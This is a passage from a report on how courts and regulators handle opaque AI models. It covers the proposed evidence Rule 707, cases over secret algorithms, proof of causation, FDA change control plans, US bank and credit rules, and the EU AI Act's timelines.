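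Another complaint was that the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that, taken literally, it includes a computer printout. Limiting the rule to AI excludes printouts, but lawyers will still argue over which software counts as AI.

Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes the objection that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into that of "machines, models and algorithms". The reporter answered that courts already do this when an expert relies on AI, and that the standard for a program shouldn't depend on whether an expert testifies about it.

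Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. In his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If such a statement were hearsay, a judge would exclude it unless an exception applied. This would work well for the officer's testimony but less well for a validated face-recognition program, because many hearsay exceptions rest on reasons to trust people, such as having no time to invent a lie. The judge would probably still have to consider the program's error rate.

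### A rule that may never arrive

In May 2026, the committee postponed a second round of public comment and arranged for specialists in technology and law to examine the draft at an event in October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the event as a chance to consider whether the rule is necessary at all.

It is not clear what the committee decided in October. Bellin writes in an abstract that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". Solum posted the abstract on October 15, the day Lexvisio gives for the meeting. Bellin's statement goes further than the committee's May report, which kept the redraft under study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

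The committee that would have to approve a new draft next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Ontario may move faster, because its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text ready in November (Wilbur, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, 2026).

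Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply only to evidence at trial, and state courts have their own rules. Judges use risk scores in bail hearings and sentencing, where the only federal evidence rules that apply are those on privilege. People challenging a score in these proceedings have usually relied on the constitutional right to due process, which guarantees a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

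### What secrecy has hidden

Most of the best-known disputes involved secret formulas, not deep networks. The FBI's DNA statistics are one example. In 2015, the bureau told crime laboratories that its tables of genetic marker frequencies had contained errors since 1999. It estimated that the corrections would change the odds of a chance match for a full DNA profile by less than a factor of two. That hardly matters when the odds are one in a billion, but a similar change could matter when a damaged sample gives odds of one in a few hundred.

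The review of New York City's DNA-mixture software is stronger evidence that testing can miss problems that reading the source code reveals. The city's laboratory had already validated the program when Judge Valerie Caproni, who later joined the evidence committee, ordered it to give the defence the source code. An expert who read the code found a function that left some data out of the calculation without making this obvious to users.

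In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave defence experts access to the code of TrueAllele, another program for interpreting DNA mixtures, which has about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, checking all of it would take one person about eight and a half years of full-time work, so the experts would have to choose which parts to read. Names and structure help experts make that choice in ordinary code, but not in a deep network's weights.

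In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing without an explanation of its secret formula or an error rate for Wisconsin's population, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court reasoned partly that Eric Loomis could check the answers and criminal history used to calculate his score. This would have helped him find factual errors, but not challenge how the formula weighed accurate information. The court also required future scores to come with written warnings, including one that nobody had completed a validation study of COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

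Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret statistical model that their school district used to rate them. The model estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and the district used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the information the company behind the model would share. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right.

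The judge dismissed their separate claim that the system was too irrational to be lawful. So a method good enough for general use could still be unfair to a teacher who had no way to find an error in her own score. The judge also noted that the company could keep its secrets, since the district could stop using the scores. In a later settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

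*State v. Arteaga* (2023) is more relevant to deep networks because it involved face recognition, and most modern face-recognition programs use them. Police in New Jersey had identified Francisco Arteaga as a robbery suspect with the help of a face-recognition search by the New York police. An appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the search. The defence had asked for the program's source code, but also for its error rates, the original and edited photographs, the other candidates the search had returned, and the qualifications of the person who ran the search.

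Most of these items concern how well the program works and how people used it. They are more useful than the source code, because a deep network's code mostly describes its layers and arithmetic, while the learned weights determine whom it matches. An expert could learn more by rerunning the search with the unedited photograph and checking whether Arteaga still appeared near the top of the list.

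### A right to interpretable AI

Garrett and Rudin go beyond disclosure and propose a presumption that any AI the government uses in criminal cases must be interpretable, so that lawyers, judges and jurors can understand it. The government would need strong evidence to justify using a black box. They argue that courts have tolerated black boxes because judges assumed interpretable models were less accurate. The comparisons of rearrest models described earlier do not support that assumption.

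The right would help defendants who cannot afford an expert to test a black box, and defendants who accept the facts in their files but object to the weight a model gave those facts.

The alternative is to give the defence enough access to test the system, have independent bodies test it too, and let lawyers cross-examine an expert about the results. This could answer many challenges, such as a dispute over one entry in a file, without an interpretable model, but only if the defence gets that access. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* argues that evidence law gives parties too few ways to examine machine output, and that cross-examination cannot expose its flaws. If the expert knows only the vendor's summary of its tests, even a skilled lawyer can show only that the expert knows little, not whether the program was wrong.

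The two approaches suit different systems. For risk scores, readable models of similar accuracy often exist, so the government would struggle to justify a black box. For face recognition, it could probably meet its burden, because no readable model is nearly as accurate as deep networks on photographs. The proposed right would therefore help defendants least with the kind of evidence that most often comes from a deep network, and for that evidence they would still depend on access, testing and experts.

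### When the version changes

Once courts have accepted a technique several times, later judges often admit it without a new hearing. This saves time if the technique stays the same. But a developer may retrain a face-recognition network every few months, and retraining can introduce new errors.

A judge's ruling that version 4 is reliable therefore does not show that version 5 is reliable, or that version 4 will be reliable in another police department that uses blurrier photographs or a lower match threshold. A useful ruling would record the version, the settings, the kind of input and the test results the judge relied on. A later judge could then check what had changed and ask for new tests only where the changes might affect reliability.

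The May draft of Rule 707 partly provides for this, since courts would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case. But the rule would not apply where a court can take judicial notice that an AI process is reliable. Judicial notice means accepting a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. If a judge took notice that a named product was reliable, the rule might not apply to a retrained version with the same name. Judges could avoid this by limiting notice to a particular version and use.

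A trial may take place a year after someone used a hosted language model, and by then the provider may have changed or withdrawn it. Even an expert with full access to the current model could not reproduce the original output. Unless someone kept the old version, the court would have only the stored input and output, and any tests carried out at the time.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

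A person who sues after being harmed usually has to prove that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a hospital's model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, doctors treat her several hours late, and she dies. Her family has to show that she would probably have lived if the model had worked properly.

Part of this is a medical question. If r₁ is the death rate with late treatment and r₀ the rate with prompt treatment, and prompt treatment never kills anyone who would have survived a delay, then the chance that the delay caused a particular death is

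(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

| | Die if treated late | Die if treated promptly | Chance that the delay caused the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt treatment helps a lot | 40% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Prompt treatment helps a little | 40% | 30% | 25% |

In the first row the family can prove that the delay was probably responsible. But they also have to show that an alarm would have prevented the delay. If doctors at this hospital act promptly on only 70% of alarms, and whether they act has nothing to do with how ill the patient is, the combined chance is

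0.7 × 0.625 ≈ 0.44

and the family would lose, although each link taken alone is more likely than not. Testimony from her doctor that he always responded to alarms could make the difference. In some American states, the family could also recover part of the damages for the lost chance of survival.

Neither calculation requires anyone to understand the model. The hard part for the family is proving that a defect in the model, or a mistake by its developer, caused the missing alarm. American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without one, such as new brakes failing on a dry road. But even a well-made sepsis model misses some patients, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect. The vendor can argue that the miss was one of the expected errors, citing the same low error rate that would have helped get the model's output admitted as evidence.

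If the family's expert suspects that the model missed her because its training data contained too few patients her age, the expert could train ten copies of the model on data with more such patients and ten on the original data, then run her record through all twenty. If nine of the first ten flag her and only one of the second ten does, the gap in the data probably caused the miss. But the expert would need the training data, the original training procedure and the exact record the model received, and the vendor or the hospital holds most of these.

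Strict liability would spare the family from proving that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove causation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers software, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

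Claimants can sometimes avoid the question by suing over what people did with the output. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, the judge let the plaintiff go ahead with a claim that the police department had failed to train its officers to use face-recognition software. The plaintiff has to prove that poor training led to his arrest, but he doesn't have to explain why the program picked his face.

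## What do regulators of medicine, banking and AI require?

Regulators can set conditions before a hospital or bank relies on a model, whereas courts usually examine one after a dispute has begun. American medical device law lets a company sell a deep network largely on the basis of test results. American bank regulators recommend that banks also examine a model's design, but they now say they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the recommendation. Applicants who are refused a loan have a legal right to be told why. The European Union's AI Act combines requirements for testing and understanding with a right to an explanation, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later.

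### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for AI devices. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two devices must have the same purpose, and technical differences between them must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

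The main evidence for a network that reads scans is usually a test on images with known diagnoses. Manufacturers sometimes add a comparison of doctors reading scans with and without the network. FDA reviewers also look at the design and the training data, but no FDA review route requires anyone to explain how the weights produce a particular output.

Whether doctors can understand software matters more in deciding if the FDA reviews it. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. A readable points score might qualify. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however well its recommendations are explained, so most of the deep networks in this report's medical examples need FDA review.

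### A change control plan, worked through

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for any change to a device, including retraining, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get that permission in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without new submissions.

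Suppose a company sells a network that flags broken wrists in adults, and it wants the network to handle a new brand of scanner. Its plan might be as follows:

- **Change:** retrain the network with images from the new scanner, keeping the same purpose, patients and type of image.
- **Method:** test each new version on 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. Half show a fracture, and 100 of those come from the new scanner. Release a version only if it meets every limit in the table below.
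- **Impact:** weigh fewer missed fractures on the new scanner against possible new errors on the old ones, and keep the previous version ready in case the update causes harm.

The limits apply to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, shown in brackets, so that a version cannot pass because of a lucky result on a few images.

| | Limit | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures caught, all scanners | 87% | 460 of 500 (89%) | 462 of 500 (90%) |
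| Fractures caught, new scanner | 80% | 84 of 100 (76%) | 90 of 100 (83%) |
| Normal X-rays cleared | 85% | 445 of 500 (86%) | 447 of 500 (86%) |

Version 2 does well overall but fails on images from the new scanner, so the company cannot release it. The company retrains the model with more images from that scanner and releases version 3, without anyone having to find out why version 2 failed.

The plan has weaknesses that a reviewer should notice. If the original network caught 450 of the 500 fractures, version 3 might have gained 30 and lost 18 that the original caught, and no limit in the table covers those losses. The company could also keep retraining until a version passed by luck. A version that really catches only 80% of fractures on the new scanner has about a 2.5% chance of passing that test. If the company tried 20 such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one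 would pass is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. A better plan would cap the number of lost fractures and the number of attempts.

If the company later wants to sell the network for children, whose growing bones look different, it would normally need a new submission. The FDA's guidance also covers labelling and quality systems. It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change falls outside a plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

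### Bank models since 2011

Banks use models to set prices, detect fraud and estimate which borrowers will default. From 2011, the main American guidance on these models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance divided validation into evaluating a model's conceptual soundness, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with outcomes, so measuring the error rate was only part of validation.

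On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which keeps all three parts. Suppose a bank uses a deep network to predict mortgage defaults:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the design makes sense. A reviewer might ask why the developers chose these inputs and which years the training data cover.
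- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with events. If the network gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% risk, about 300 should default. If 360 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, provided that the borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession they don't.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the network still works as customers, products and markets change.

Reviewing a model's design can reveal a fault before it shows up in the outcomes. A mortgage-default model might be trained only on data from years of rising house prices, when borrowers in trouble could usually sell their homes and repay the loan. Its predictions would match outcomes every year until prices fell. A reviewer who checked the dates of the training data could raise the problem before then, without examining the model's weights.

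The new guidance is flexible about how much of a model a reviewer must understand. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore compare its network with a second model without trying to interpret either, but the comparison would not reveal any fault the two models shared.

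A bank that buys a model might not receive its code, data or method. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. This is more than a hospital needs to do to buy an FDA-cleared device.

### Guidance that banks may ignore

Banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with the 2026 guidance, according to the OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may also need it.

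The agencies' main guidance on validation covers conventional deep networks but excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, because the agencies consider these "novel and rapidly evolving". These are also the models that their developers understand least. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, and they expect banks to choose suitable controls in the meantime.

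PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that bank regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of which are too small to be the main audience for the federal guidance.

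The OCC (2026) has also published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. Its sixteen components include human control, testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability, but none is titled "interpretability".

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders must follow separate, older rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. These entitle an applicant who is refused to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant that their score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds in its official interpretation of the regulation that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the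 applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can therefore help someone who was mistaken for another borrower, or who could pay down a debt and reapply, but it is little help to someone disputing how the model weighed correct facts.

Choosing the principal reasons takes some judgment even with a readable scorecard. The official interpretation accepts more than one method. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 120 and an applicant scores 60:

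| Factor | Applicant | People who just qualified | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 45 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| Card balances | 10 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |

One method gives card balances as the main reason, and the other gives the payment record. A lender can list all the factors if there are only three. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, so when there are a hundred factors, the choice of method may determine which ones the lender lists.

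A deep network has no column of points to compare, so the lender has to use a post hoc method to assign each factor a share of the score. The shares depend on the method and the baseline, as they did for the two-unit network earlier. The lender can test the resulting list by changing the named factors to values typical of someone who barely qualified and rescoring the application. If the new score is still far from approval, the list has probably left out a principal reason. If the new score is good enough for approval, changing the named factors was enough to reverse the decision, but changing other factors might have reversed it too.

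The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. The bureau warned in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these explanations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

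The CFPB withdrew this document in May 2025, along with 66 others. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this would reduce the burden on companies. It did not argue that the 2022 document had misread the law, and withdrawing guidance does not repeal the underlying statute or regulation. The duty to give accurate reasons therefore remains, with no exception for complex models.

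Later changes to Regulation B don't appear to affect this duty either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to refusal notices among the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. But the amendments did remove the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. Each refusal notice covers only one decision, so it is a poor substitute for comparing the model's results across groups.

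### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when the system has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring, policing or the courts. The second is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

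Providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, will have to both test them and make them understandable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state that accuracy. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the banks and hospitals that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

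None of these requirements amounts to a ban on black boxes. A hospital could interpret "82% risk of fracture" correctly without knowing how the network arrived at that figure, if it knew how often such predictions were right, for which patients, and when they became unreliable. The oversight duty assumes that people can recognise a bad output, but in the experiments described earlier, doctors who saw explanations still made errors by following a biased model.

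The Act has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use.

### Which parts apply now

The high-risk requirements should have applied from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets these dates:

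| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 to 15, Annex III uses | Transparency, oversight, accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 to 15, Annex I products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |

The last two dates follow from the Act's general starting date, since the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on these articles yet. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

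A credit-scoring network first sold before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change. A provider that wants to keep the exemption may delay a major repair, even one that would make the system safer.

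### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

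The right applies even if a human made the final decision, such as an official who relied on a score. A European refused a loan could use it. The right does not cover most medical devices, because those fall under Annex I, so a patient whose doctor relied on a tumour detector generally could not use it.

Europeans already have a narrower right to an explanation under data-protection law, which applies when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company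 can produce such a counterfactual explanation by rerunning a black-box model with different data.

### Who has to understand the model

The regimes differ most in whom they expect to understand something about the model, and what.

| Rule | Role of test results | Who must understand what | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Main evidence | Nobody has to explain individual outputs | Binding |
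| US bank guidance | Two of the three parts of validation | The bank's reviewers: whether the design is sound | Advisory; excludes generative AI |
| US credit notices | None | The applicant: the principal reasons | Binding |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Providers must declare accuracy | The deployer: how to interpret the output, and its limits | Not yet applicable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The affected person: the system's role and the decision's main elements | Formally applicable, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |

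A company could meet every requirement in the table with a deep network that nobody can interpret, if it could test the network freely. Bank reviewers can examine the data and benchmark the results, and a lender can rerun an application to check its reasons. The credit rule is the hardest to meet through testing because the reasons have to be accurate for each applicant. A lender whose explanation method is right for 95% of refusals would still send inaccurate notices to 500 of every 10,000 people it refuses. Those people could not easily tell, because they cannot run the model.

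There is little public evidence of how well companies comply. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many banks review their models' design properly. The CFPB says it is cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, which leaves more of the checking to other regulators and to applicants who sue. In Europe, the main duties have not yet taken effect. Medicine has the best public record because the FDA publishes recalls and reports of harm. But medical regulation relies mainly on test results, and, as noted earlier, few authorised AI products came with plans for surveillance after release, so there is often no plan to repeat the tests.
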